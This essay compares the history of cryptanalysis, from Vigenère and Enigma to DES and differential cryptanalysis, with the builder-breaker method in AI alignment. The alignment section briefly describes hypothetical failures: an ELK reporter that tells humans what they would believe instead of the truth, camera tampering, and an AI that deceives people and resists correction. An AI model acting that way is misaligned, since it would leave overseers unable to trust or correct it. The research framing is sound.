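# The history of cryptanalysis as a model for progress in AI alignment

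## What a break is, and what the comparison claims

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat a cryptographic scheme without having its key. Cryptography, the design of such schemes, owes much of its maturity to cryptanalysis, because analysts broke the ciphers and protocols that designers proposed, and later designers took account of what had gone wrong. Diffie and Hellman (1976) wrote in *New Directions in Cryptography*, the paper that introduced public-key cryptography, that few systems can resist a concerted attack by skilled analysts, and that many systems once supposed secure were later broken.

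Over roughly the last decade, some AI alignment researchers have hoped that their field could mature in the same way. They propose methods for making AI systems act as their developers or users intend, look for cases where the methods would fail, and expect to learn durable principles from the failures. Other researchers think the two fields differ too much for alignment to progress this way. Following the argument requires a fairly exact understanding of the terms "scheme", "attack" and "break", which have narrower meanings in cryptography than in ordinary speech.

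### Ciphers, signatures and hash functions

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, which the intended receiver can turn back. Diffie and Hellman define it as a family of invertible transformations S_K, one for each value of a parameter K, the key. The sender computes C = S_K(P) from the plaintext P, and the receiver, who holds the same K, applies the inverse to recover P. In the Caesar cipher, every letter moves three places along the alphabet, so A becomes D. If the number of places is treated as the key, there are 25 useful ciphers, and the correspondents can change the key without changing the method. A public-key cipher has two keys, one for enciphering and one for deciphering. Its owner can publish the enciphering key because nobody can feasibly compute the deciphering key from it.

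A digital signature is a piece of data that ties a message to its author. Everyone else, including the recipient, must be able to check it but unable to produce it. Diffie and Hellman had in mind commercial disputes in which a stockbroker forges a client's orders, or a client disowns a genuine order after it has lost money.

A hash function uses no key and turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest, which serves as the message's fingerprint. Two messages with the same digest form a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more messages than digests, but the designer promises that nobody can find one. Signers usually sign the digest instead of the whole message, so a forger who finds a collision can transfer a signature from one of the two messages to the other.

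"Scheme" covers all of these, and protocols too, provided that the designer has specified them completely.

### Attack models

Calling a cipher secure means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. An attack model describes those attackers. In his lecture slides *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the computer scientist David Evans (2019) divides the model into the attacker's goals and capabilities, and divides the capabilities into information, actions and resources. The goal may be to recover the key, to read one message, or only to learn some small fact about it. The resources are time, memory and money. Cryptographers almost always assume that the attacker knows the general system and lacks only the key, which follows a nineteenth-century rule called Kerckhoffs' principle.

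Four standard attack models differ in what the attacker can see and do. A simple substitution cipher illustrates the differences. Its key is a secret table showing which letter replaces each of the 26 letters.

In a ciphertext-only attack, the analyst has only intercepted ciphertext. The letter e makes up about 13 per cent of English text, so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for e. The analyst then continues with the next most common letters and with likely words. Diffie and Hellman call a ciphertext-only attack the weakest threat and regard any system that succumbs to it as totally insecure.

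In a known-plaintext attack, the analyst has some plaintext and the matching ciphertext. If the analyst knows that a letter opens with "Dear Sir", they can read off six entries of the table, those for D, E, A, R, S and I. Such pairs are common because firms issue press releases, and governments publish diplomatic notes, after sending the same text in cipher.

In a chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst composes messages and sees how they look enciphered. A single message, the alphabet from A to Z, is now enough, since its ciphertext is the whole key. Diffie and Hellman point out that an analyst could arrange this in practice by sending a business proposal to a competitor, who enciphers it for transmission to headquarters. Military radar can also make the attack possible. An aircraft proves that it is friendly by enciphering whatever challenge the radar sends, so when it flies over enemy territory,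 the enemy can send challenges of its own.

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the analyst can have ciphertexts of his choice deciphered. Diffie and Hellman did not list this attack in 1976, but Evans's slides include it as a standard one. It gives the analyst nothing new against the substitution cipher, because he gets the same table by having chosen plaintexts enciphered. But it breaks ElGamal, a public-key cipher of the 1980s that resists chosen-plaintext attack under standard assumptions. An ElGamal sender multiplies the message, a number m, by a random mask, and sends the result with a hint from which only the key's owner can compute the mask. The rules forbid the analyst to submit the ciphertext he wants to read, so he doubles the masked number, submits it with the same hint, receives 2m, and halves it to get m.

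A scheme that is secure under one attack model can be worthless under another. Diffie and Hellman recommended certifying systems under the harsher models, partly because these match working conditions better and expose weak designs sooner. Later cryptographers restated the models as exact mathematical games, which modern security proofs depend on.

### Security levels, and why a break may be useless

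A cipher with an n-bit key has 2^n possible keys, so an attacker who tries them one by one needs at most 2^n trials, and half as many on average. *Computer Security/Lecture Notes*, a set of university course notes, treats this exhaustive search, or brute force, as the baseline for all other attacks. Cryptographers express the strength of a scheme on the same scale. A scheme has a security level of n bits if they estimate that the best known attack takes about 2^n operations.

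Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible key, so the search soon becomes too long for any computer. A computer that could test 10^18 keys a second would try every 56-bit key, the size used in DES, the American standard cipher of 1977, in less than a tenth of a second. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10^38 keys of 128 bits would take it about eleven trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

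The number of keys sets only an upper limit on a cipher's security. The substitution cipher has about 4 × 10^26 possible tables, or 88 bits, and the same computer would need about thirteen years to try them all, yet a patient amateur can solve a long enough message with a pencil. Diffie and Hellman recount that in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries people often argued for a cipher's strength by counting its keys, and that even the algebraist Cardano made this mistake. For hash functions, collisions set a lower limit. If a digest has n bits, an attacker who hashes random messages can expect a collision after about 2^(n/2) of them, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably contains a shared birthday. A 160-bit digest therefore offers at most about 80 bits of security against collisions.

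A break is an attack that achieves a stated goal with less work than the designers claimed it would take. An attack can count as a break even if nobody could carry it out. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Bruce Schneier (2000) gives the example of a cipher that takes 2^128 encryptions to break by brute force. An attack that takes 2^110 encryptions is a break because it requires about 260,000 times less work, though it would still take his hypothetical computer some forty million years. A break may also require impractical amounts of storage or chosen plaintext (2^56 blocks, for example). Schneier calls such a result a "certificational weakness", meaning evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised. Even AES-128, one of the most widely used ciphers in the world, is broken under a strict reading of this definition. Since 2011 cryptographers have known an attack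 on it that takes about 2^126.1 operations, which improves on brute force by less than a factor of four, and the cipher remains in general use.

Cryptanalysts have two practical reasons for using "break" so strictly. The first is that attacks improve. Most modern ciphers apply the same scrambling step many times, in rounds, and analysts begin with versions that have fewer rounds, such as DES with eight instead of sixteen. According to Schneier, most breaks start on these reduced versions and reach the full cipher later, sometimes years later. The second is that replacing a cipher is slow. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a preview report on cryptanalysis by AI agents, puts the design and standardisation of a new cipher at five to ten years, so a field that waited for a practical attack would start looking for a successor too late.

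Breaks also differ in how easily other people can confirm them. Some come with a witness, an object that lets anyone check the result quickly. Liu and colleagues print two different messages that give the same 160-bit digest under a weakened version of Keccak, the function behind the hash standard SHA-3. This version has a smaller internal state and only six rounds. SHA-3 has 24 rounds, and the result does not break it. A short program can confirm the collision in milliseconds, so readers don't have to trust the analysts or follow their mathematics.

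A theoretical break has no such object. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of tasks for testing whether language models can do cryptanalysis, leaves out theoretical breaks because it can only score attacks that run, and it explains that many published breaks need infeasible time, data or computing power. The evidence for an attack that takes, say, 2^150 operations is a derivation on paper, which other specialists check line by line. The analysts may also run the attack against a weakened version of the scheme as an illustration.

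### Alignment and the builder-breaker method

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including where they cannot check its behaviour, which is where most of the difficulty lies. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary vault that an AI system runs to protect a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for the judges to follow. One of them might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and produce the same video. The prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not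 predict the video correctly. The problem posed in the report is how to train the model to reveal what it represents.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* approaches its problem through a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which the method would fail. The builder first suggests training a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions, on easy scenes where humans know the right answer, hoping it will also answer honestly about hard ones. The breaker supplies a test case in which the model and the humans represent the world by different networks of variables. The builder says training should produce a reporter that translates the model's variables into human ones. The breaker replies that it could instead produce one that gives the answer a human would believe after watching the video. The two reporters give identical answers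 on the easy scenes, so the training data cannot distinguish them, and the builder needs a new proposal. The breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely, because the method is supposed to work in the worst case. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a commentary on this approach, treats the game as cooperative and close to the ordinary practice of philosophers.

### The inference

Christiano (2021) draws the comparison to cryptanalysis himself in *My research methodology*. He writes that at the beginning of modern cryptography, one could have described the method as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret, and that these stories only gradually became exact definitions. As an argument, the comparison runs as follows.

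1. In cryptography, analysts broke one scheme after another, and the breaks led to open review, design rules and security proofs.
2. Researchers are now breaking alignment proposals as well.
3. Alignment can therefore expect to follow a similar path.

Liu and colleagues summarise the history that supports the first step. Scrutiny of DES produced a general method of attack and measurable criteria for resisting it, which shaped DES's successor, AES. Collisions in the hash function MD5 pushed the field towards SHA-3. Diffie and Hellman describe an earlier period, when mathematical arguments for security failed repeatedly and cryptographers turned to certifying systems by attacking them. The two thought that proof might one day return as the best method of certification. The second step has support from the researchers concerned. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to submit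 ideas on the vault problem, the Alignment Research Center admitted that for every training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give plainly bad answers despite knowing better.

How strong the conclusion is depends on what counts as a similar path. Christiano thinks researchers will at best have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible way for the method to go wrong, rather than a literal proof of safety. That is closer to certification by attack than to the proofs that Diffie and Hellman thought could return.

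The conclusion follows from the two facts only if three further premises hold, and alignment researchers disagree about whether those premises hold in their field.

The inference from cryptanalysis to alignment depends partly on people being able to recognise a break when they have one. A cryptographer states in advance what the attacker may do and what counts as success, and often ends with a witness, such as a recovered key, that settles the matter. A researcher trying to break an alignment proposal usually ends with a story about how it could fail. Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists correction, and he concedes that "plausible story" is imprecise. For the inference to hold, researchers who start out disagreeing must be able to settle whether a given story defeats a given proposal.

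Failures must also teach designers something beyond the case at hand. Schneier's course relies on this. Once students have read how differential cryptanalysis works against DES, he has them use it to attack FEAL, LOKI, Khafre and several other ciphers. The technique follows how a difference between two inputs spreads through a cipher's rounds. The counterpart in alignment would be a failure story that rules out a whole family of methods. Christiano tries to tell such stories, and if every method fails, he hopes to merge them into one account of why the problem is hard.

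Finally, the inference assumes that alignment researchers will find the important failures while they can still change the systems concerned. Broken ciphers harmed their users, sometimes greatly, but the field survived each failure and cryptographers designed new ciphers. Christiano says he works with stories partly for speed, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

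## Ciphers broken in secret, Kerckhoffs' rule and Shannon's proof, to 1949

Before the 1970s, most people who broke ciphers worked for governments and had good reason to keep their work secret. *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, describes an early French case. Henri IV intercepted enciphered letters from his opponents in the Catholic League to the Spanish government and had the mathematician François Viète find the key, which let the king follow the League's plans for nearly two years. If Viète had published his method, the League would presumably have changed its cipher.

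When an analyst broke a cipher, its other users therefore got little warning. This is how the Vigenère cipher remained reputed to be secure for some three hundred years.

### The Vigenère cipher

The Vigenère cipher defeats the letter count that solves a simple substitution cipher, because it changes the substitution from one letter to the next. The correspondents agree on a keyword, write it repeatedly above the message, and move each message letter along the alphabet by an amount set by the key letter above it (no places for A, one for B, two for C and so on). The key CID gives shifts of 2, 8 and 3 in rotation, so E becomes G, M or H depending on its position, and a count over the whole ciphertext no longer identifies E.

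Blaise de Vigenère, a French diplomat, explained the cipher in a 1586 book, and the Italian Giambattista Porta had published a related one in 1563. Kerckhoffs collected later opinions of such systems. Cospi, secretary to the Grand Duke of Tuscany, set them aside as almost impossible to solve. Voltaire thought that anyone who claimed to read an enciphered letter without knowing its subject was a worse charlatan than someone who claimed to understand a language he had never learned. In Kerckhoffs's time, General Lewal, a former head of the French staff college, still called ciphers with changing alphabets unreadable. Kerckhoffs doubted that a man of Cospi's talent had failed to solve them, and suspected that codebreakers had always hidden their methods from outsiders.

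Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, solved Vigenère ciphers in the 1850s but never published his method, which historians found among his papers in the twentieth century. Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, published a solution in 1863. Twenty years later, Kerckhoffs knew of no other original work in print.

The attack exploits the repetition of the keyword. If the same fragment of plaintext falls twice under the same part of the keyword, it produces the same fragment of ciphertext, and the distance between the two is a multiple of the keyword's length. Kerckhoffs demonstrates this on a French message of 36 letters, set out here in groups of five:

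RMUUW QPMQG XHWBG GKKKN ITMUX WWTMG GXHEP H

| Repeated fragment | Starts at letters | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| GXH | 10 and 31 | 21 = 3 × 7 |
| MU | 2 and 23 | 21 = 3 × 7 |
| GG | 15 and 30 | 15 = 3 × 5 |
| TM | 22 and 28 | 6 = 3 × 2 |

The distances have the common factor 3, so the keyword probably has three letters. KK also occurs twice, one letter apart, but only because two different pairs of plaintext letters happened to encrypt to it. Kerckhoffs warns that such coincidences can happen with pairs but are rare with longer fragments.

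The analyst now writes the ciphertext in three columns. The sender shifted every letter in a column by the same amount, so each column is a Caesar cipher. G is the most common letter in the first column, M in the second and H in the third. If all three stand for E, the shifts are 2, 8 and 3, and the key is CID. The message reads "Personne ne peut déchiffrer votre dépêche", which means "Nobody can decipher your dispatch".

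Each extra letter in the keyword gives the analyst only one more Caesar cipher to solve, if the message is long enough. Kerckhoffs also solved a set of short dispatches that all used the same 22-letter phrase as their key. He wrote them one under another, so that each column held letters enciphered with the same key letter. He concluded that every message needs its own key.

Publication alone did not make designers and users take notice. Two decades after Kasiski's book, Kerckhoffs found French teachers recommending ciphers for wartime use that a moderately experienced analyst could solve in under an hour.

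### Kerckhoffs' six requirements

Kerckhoffs was a Dutchman who taught German in Paris and, according to Petitcolas in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a keen supporter of the artificial language Volapük. He wrote for French officers and told them embarrassing stories. In one, an enciphered dispatch reached the war ministry on a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and the son solved it within a few hours.

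Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher:

1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and it must do no harm if the enemy obtains it.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they wish.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
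6. It must be easy to use, without great mental effort or a long list of rules.

He drew these from the needs of an army. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious system and drop it when they please. Commanders who must correspond throughout a war cannot easily change systems, and they must not carry papers that would help the enemy if captured. The telegraph added further limits, because clerks could not transmit invented signs and an enemy could tap the line. In 1870 a German officer discovered the French cable in the Seine, and German newspapers later wrote that the lack of a safe cipher between Paris and the provinces had greatly helped the besiegers.

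Kerckhoffs wrote that everybody accepted the last three requirements but not the first three. Some officers argued that orders in war matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to solve is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that a besieged commander's message to a relieving army stays sensitive for longer, and that once the enemy had solved one dispatch, the enemy could immediately read every other dispatch in the same key. The officers answered that an army could always change the key, but Kerckhoffs thought it unwise to count on this in the confusion of a long campaign.

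Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" in the second requirement to mean the secrecy of tables, codebooks and machines, as distinct from the key. The French army then used a codebook, a dictionary that gives a number for each word or phrase. If many officers carried one, the enemy could capture a copy in any engagement, so in practice the army restricted cipher to its most senior commanders. Kerckhoffs recalls that in Napoleon's Spanish war a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Officers can replace a compromised key far more easily than a compromised codebook.

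The requirement concerns what happens if the enemy learns the design, not whether the designer publishes it, so an army can satisfy it with a cipher it keeps secret. The modern principle, as Petitcolas defines it, likewise concerns only what cryptographers should assume. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare computer security with AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a sound design may make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy and add that it tends to weaken designs indirectly over time.

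Kerckhoffs had a separate argument for openness. He wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach publicly and neighbouring countries could copy. Officers who had learned to break ciphers would avoid mistakes that reveal keys. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, read the article as a defence of publishing attacks as well as designs. Few governments or manufacturers followed that advice, and analysts were still breaking secret commercial ciphers more than a century later.

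### Enigma

Enigma was the main cipher machine of the German armed forces in the Second World War. When an operator pressed a letter, current passed through a plugboard and three rotating drums to a fixed reflecting drum, which sent it back through the machine by another path to light a lamp. The right-hand drum turned one place at each keystroke, so the substitution changed with every letter. The sequence repeated only after nearly 17,000 letters, which was too long for Kasiski's method to work.

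The reflecting drum was a structural weakness. It connected its contacts in pairs, so at any one position the machine divided the alphabet into thirteen pairs of letters, and if pressing X lit Y, pressing Y lit X. This let the receiver decipher with the same settings, but it also meant that no letter could ever be enciphered as itself.

German procedure added a second weakness. In *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, Rejewski (1980) describes how he used both weaknesses in 1932 as a young mathematician in the Polish cipher bureau. All operators began the day from the same secret setting. For each message, the operator chose three letters as a message key, enciphered them twice from that setting, and sent the resulting six letters at the start of the message. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second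 and fifth, and the third and sixth.

Suppose three messages begin DMQ VBN, VON PUY and PUC FMQ. Their first and fourth letters give the links D to V, V to P and P to F, which join into a chain. With about eighty messages from one day, Rejewski could complete the chains, and every chain closed into a loop. On one day the loops contained 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters. He proved that loops of each length must occur in even numbers, because each link combines the thirteen letter pairs from the machine's first position with the thirteen from its fourth.

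He used the loops to work out which letters the machine had paired. On that day A and S each formed a loop of one letter, so the machine must have paired A with S at both positions, and any message that began with A had a key beginning with S. Longer loops left several possible pairings. The six positions together had thousands of possible combinations, sometimes tens of thousands, but operators liked keys such as JJJ, and he found the right combination by guessing at their habits.

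Rejewski could then write six equations for the machine's wiring. *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* explains that they were valid on days when only the right-hand drum moved during the six letters. The equations still had too many unknowns to solve easily. In December 1932 French intelligence supplied tables of German keys, including the plugboard settings, which Rejewski used to calculate the wiring of the right-hand drum. He also had to know how the keyboard was connected to the drums. The British codebreaker Dilly Knox was still struggling with this in 1939, but according to the BBC's *How Poles cracked Nazi Enigma secret*, Rejewski had guessed correctly that the wires ran in alphabetical order.

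The Germans changed the order of the drums from time to time to increase the number of keys. This eventually put each drum in the right-hand position, so Rejewski could apply the same calculation to all three. Tuma (2003) stresses that the French tables came from two different quarters of the year. The plugboard also gave less protection than its designers expected. Its six cables allowed about 100 billion arrangements, but they changed only the letters in the loops, not the loops' lengths. The Poles therefore catalogued the loop lengths for all 105,456 combinations of drum order and position, and looked up each day's pattern to identify the drum setting.

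In September 1938 the Germans gave up the common daily setting, and in May 1940 the army and air force stopped enciphering the message key twice. The Poles had told British analysts everything in July 1939, and by May 1940 the British were developing other methods. They guessed a stretch of plaintext, or crib, often the fixed opening of a routine report, and slid it along the ciphertext. Because no letter could stand for itself, they could reject every position where a letter of the crib matched the letter below it. German operators helped them by choosing predictable keys and by repeating messages in weaker ciphers that the British could already read. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), reports that in March 1944 Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, worked on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval Enigma, and solved the keys for over half of them. The share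 was 62 per cent for the air force and 30 per cent for the army.

None of this reached the people responsible for Enigma. German experts investigated the security of their ciphers many times, and according to Ratcliff every investigation certified them as secure. *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, reports that the Germans preferred other explanations, blaming secret agents and loose talk after the British sank the *Bismarck*, and British radar when convoys avoided their submarines. They changed their procedures and added drums, which sometimes stopped the British from reading messages for a while, but they kept the reflecting drum until the end of the war.

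The Allies, meanwhile, used what they read to close leaks in their own communications, so the breaks improved Allied security but not the security of the people whose cipher had failed. The British government admitted the scale of its success only in 1974. Rejewski described his 1980 article as the first publication of the mathematics, so a designer outside the secret services could not have learned from the mathematics for nearly half a century.

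### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, an American mathematician at Bell Laboratories, also began his work on ciphers in secret. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) grew out of a confidential report. Shannon dated the report to September 1946, but History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* dates it to September 1945. Like Kerckhoffs, he assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run realistic. The theory also loses little by making it. If the enemy does not know which of three ciphers the sender used, one can treat the choice as part of the key, to which it adds at most 1.6 bits.

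Shannon then asked when a ciphertext gives the enemy no information at all. Before intercepting anything, the enemy has some estimate P(M) of the probability of each possible message M. After seeing the ciphertext E, he has a revised estimate P(M | E). A cipher has perfect secrecy if

P(M | E) = P(M)

for every message and every ciphertext, whatever the original estimates were. The definition puts no limit on the enemy's time or computing power.

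The smallest example is a one-bit message, such as "yes" or "no". The correspondents toss a fair coin beforehand and keep the result as their key. If it is heads, they send 0 for yes and 1 for no. If it is tails, they swap the two.

Let p be the enemy's estimate that the message is yes, and suppose that he intercepts a 0. If the message is yes, he sees a 0 only when the coin was heads, which has probability 1/2. If it is no, he sees a 0 only when the coin was tails, also with probability 1/2. The total probability of a 0 is therefore p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

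P(yes | 0) = (p × 1/2) / (1/2) = p.

The same calculation works for a 1, which completes the proof. An enemy who was 90 per cent sure of a yes is still 90 per cent sure. The coin has to be fair. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a 0 raises his estimate from 90 to about 93 per cent.

For a longer message, the sender uses a fresh coin toss for every bit. This method is called the one-time pad. According to Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography*, Gilbert Vernam first described it in 1917 for telegraph messages. People had long thought it unbreakable, but Shannon's definition made a proof possible.

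He also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. For any ciphertext the enemy might intercept, every possible message must produce it under some key, or the enemy could rule that message out. Each message needs a different key, because the receiver could not read the ciphertext if one key turned it back into more than one message. There are 2^n messages of n bits, so there must be at least 2^n keys, and the key must be at least n bits long. With two-bit messages and a one-bit key, any ciphertext would let the enemy eliminate at least two of the four messages. Compressing the text first reduces the amount of key needed, but only because it shortens the message.

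### Why the breaking continued

The proof applies to a random key that the correspondents use once, and both conditions are easy to violate. Shannon notes that if they take the key from the text of a book, an analyst can usually recover the message, because both texts have the regularities of ordinary language. If they use the same random key for two messages, adding the two ciphertexts bit by bit, without carrying, cancels the key and leaves a combination of the two plaintexts. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued some one-time pad pages twice, so American analysts in the project later called Venona were able to read part of the traffic.

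Even when used correctly, the one-time pad is impractical for most purposes. The correspondents must securely exchange in advance a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. Shannon recommended perfect systems for the highest levels of command, or where there are few possible messages. The one-time pad also fails Kerckhoffs' third requirement, because nobody can memorise a key as long as a campaign's correspondence. Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a mathematically unbreakable system was impossible under his conditions, and Shannon's theorem confirms this for keys short enough to memorise.

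Nearly everyone therefore went on using short keys, which the theorem showed could not give perfect secrecy. Once the enemy has enough ciphertext, usually only one message fits it. Shannon estimated that this takes about 30 letters for simple substitution in English. Beyond that point, the cipher's security depends entirely on how much work it takes to find that message, and Shannon had no proof that the work would be large for any practical cipher.

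Shannon advised designers to spread the statistical patterns of the plaintext over long stretches of ciphertext, which he called diffusion, and to make the relation between the key and the ciphertext as complex as possible, which he called confusion. But he admitted that these ideas were hard to state precisely enough for theorems. He also observed that analysts had invented new attacks to break many systems that resisted all the known ones. To guard against this, he suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. Cryptographers turned this idea into formal proofs in the 1980s.

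Designers without such a proof had to learn from earlier attacks. Pommerening writes in *Theoretical Security* that apart from Shannon's theory there are still almost no mathematically proved conditions sufficient to make a cipher secure. Cryptographers have derived many necessary conditions from methods of attack, and for lack of anything better they design ciphers to meet those.

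## Public ciphers and design rules learned from attacks, 1973 to 2017

In the early 1970s, cryptographers outside government had no serious cipher to study. Armies kept theirs secret, and few universities taught the subject. This changed in May 1973, when the National Bureau of Standards (NBS, later renamed NIST) invited anyone to submit a design for a standard cipher to protect the American government's unclassified computer data. The bureau intended to publish the full specification, so its criteria included Kerckhoffs' principle.

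According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the project, none of the first submissions met the criteria. IBM answered a second call in 1974 with a cipher it had begun developing after a bank asked for a way to protect its cash machines. NBS published the specification for comment in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. DES became the most widely used cipher in the world, and a generation of cryptanalysts learned cryptanalysis by attacking it.

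### The dispute over DES

Critics thought the 56-bit key, which has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, was too short. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman published a paper design for a machine that would find one key a day. Richard Clayton, a Cambridge security researcher, puts its price at $20 million. Officials at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) said a search on their existing computers would take 17,000 years. An NBS workshop report (1977) records an estimate of at least $72 million for a search machine that would be ready in 1990. Another participant put the cost at $200 million and thought nobody would ever build one. The bureau promised to review the standard every five years. The critics replied that some data would stay sensitive for longer, and that a widely used cipher would be very hard to replace.

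Critics also distrusted the design. IBM had published every detail of DES but would not explain how it had chosen the S-boxes, eight small tables that do most of the scrambling. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign ciphers for the American government, had advised IBM and asked it to keep quiet. Some critics suspected that the NSA had planted a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let it read messages. In its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design. The underlying study was classified, so the critics could not check this finding.

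### Differential cryptanalysis

DES enciphers 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds. Each round takes one 32-bit half of the block, stretches it to 48 bits by using some bits twice, and combines it with 48 bits of the key using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The S-boxes then replace each group of six bits with four. The round reorders the resulting 32 bits, XORs them with the other half of the block, and swaps the halves. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, an analyst could find the key by solving simultaneous equations.

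The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying differential cryptanalysis in 1988. In this attack, the analyst follows two messages through the cipher and tracks only their difference, which is the XOR of the two. If the inputs to an S-box are m XOR k and m′ XOR k, where k is the key, their difference is m XOR m′ because the two copies of k cancel. The analyst therefore knows the difference between the inputs without knowing either of them.

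The analyst cannot be sure what difference will come out of the S-box, but some differences are much more likely than others. In the first S-box of DES, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100. Only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur among these pairs, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight pairs, compared with two if the differences were spread evenly. The analyst can therefore predict 0010 and be right a quarter of the time.

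A differential trail is a series of such predictions, one for each round. The best trail against DES starts with a difference in only one half of the block, placed so that it enters three neighbouring S-boxes. All three S-boxes give the same output for both messages with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. When they do, the other half of the block remains free of differences. That half enters the S-boxes in the next round, and because it is identical in both messages, the outputs are identical too. After these two rounds the block has the same difference as at the start, and the trail repeats. A thirteen-round trail includes six uncertain rounds, so its probability is (1/234)^6, or about 2^-47.2.

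Biham and Shamir (1993) apply this trail to rounds 2 to 14 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*.

1. The analyst has the target encipher groups of 2^13 chosen plaintexts. The first round can disturb only 12 bits of the difference he wants, so he includes every possible setting of those bits. Each group contains 2^24 usable pairs, and in 2^12 of them the disturbance cancels.
2. He looks for "right pairs", which followed the trail all the way. Their ciphertexts must satisfy a condition on 20 particular bits. This and a few further tests leave about one pair per group, and most of the remaining pairs are still wrong ones.
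3. He assumes that each remaining pair is right and works out which keys are consistent with it. For the last round he knows the actual bits that met the key, because they appear in the ciphertext. If an S-box turned 110100 into 0010, only 16 of its 64 inputs are possible, so only 16 settings of the six key bits are possible too. On average, an S-box leaves about four.
4. He combines these clues into complete keys and tests each one on a message. A wrong pair produces only wrong keys. A right pair always leads to the correct one.

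About 2^35 groups give a 58 per cent chance of at least one right pair. Biham and Shamir used a second trail at the same time, which reduced the number of chosen plaintexts needed to 2^47. The calculation takes as much work as 2^37 DES encryptions. A brute-force search needs up to 2^55 encryptions, because a symmetry in DES halves the number of keys to try.

The attack on versions with fewer rounds shows how the cost grows.

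| Rounds of DES | Chosen plaintexts needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2^14 |
| 10 | 2^24 |
| 12 | 2^31 |
| 14 | 2^39 |
| 16 | 2^47 |

From ten rounds on, every two extra rounds multiply the number of chosen plaintexts the attack needs by about 234. At that rate, attacking an 18-round DES would take 2^55 chosen plaintexts, which is no better than brute force. Designers could now calculate how many rounds a cipher needed to resist a particular attack.

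### What IBM had known

After Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained why DES's sixteen rounds had almost been enough to resist it. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) writes that IBM knew about the attack by 1974, called it the "T attack", and designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduced America's advantage over other countries.

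Several of the criteria he published are numerical. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference, so an attacker who predicts the output difference is right at most a quarter of the time. If two inputs differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two. The reordering step must send the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next round (some bits go to two). Under IBM's rules, a trail must pass through many active S-boxes (those whose two inputs differ), and each one reduces the trail's probability by a factor of at least four.

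Coppersmith had helped to design DES and had an obvious interest in defending it, but the cipher supports his account. He says that the team had identified the trail with three neighbouring S-boxes as the most promising one for an attacker, and had added a rule to make it as improbable as they could. They reduced its probability to 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, and Biham and Shamir later used the same trail. It is hard to see how IBM could have reached this rule without knowing the attack.

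The secrecy did not hurt DES, but it left other designers to repeat mistakes that IBM knew how to avoid. Early forms of the attack broke FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, between 1988 and 1990. Biham and Shamir's book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* describes the ciphers that followed DES as products of ad hoc arguments with no theoretical justification. Outsiders had the DES specification from 1975, and by 1976 a group that included Diffie and Hellman had worked out several of the S-box rules, but they could not tell what the rules were for because they did not know the attack.

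### Linear cryptanalysis and the search machine

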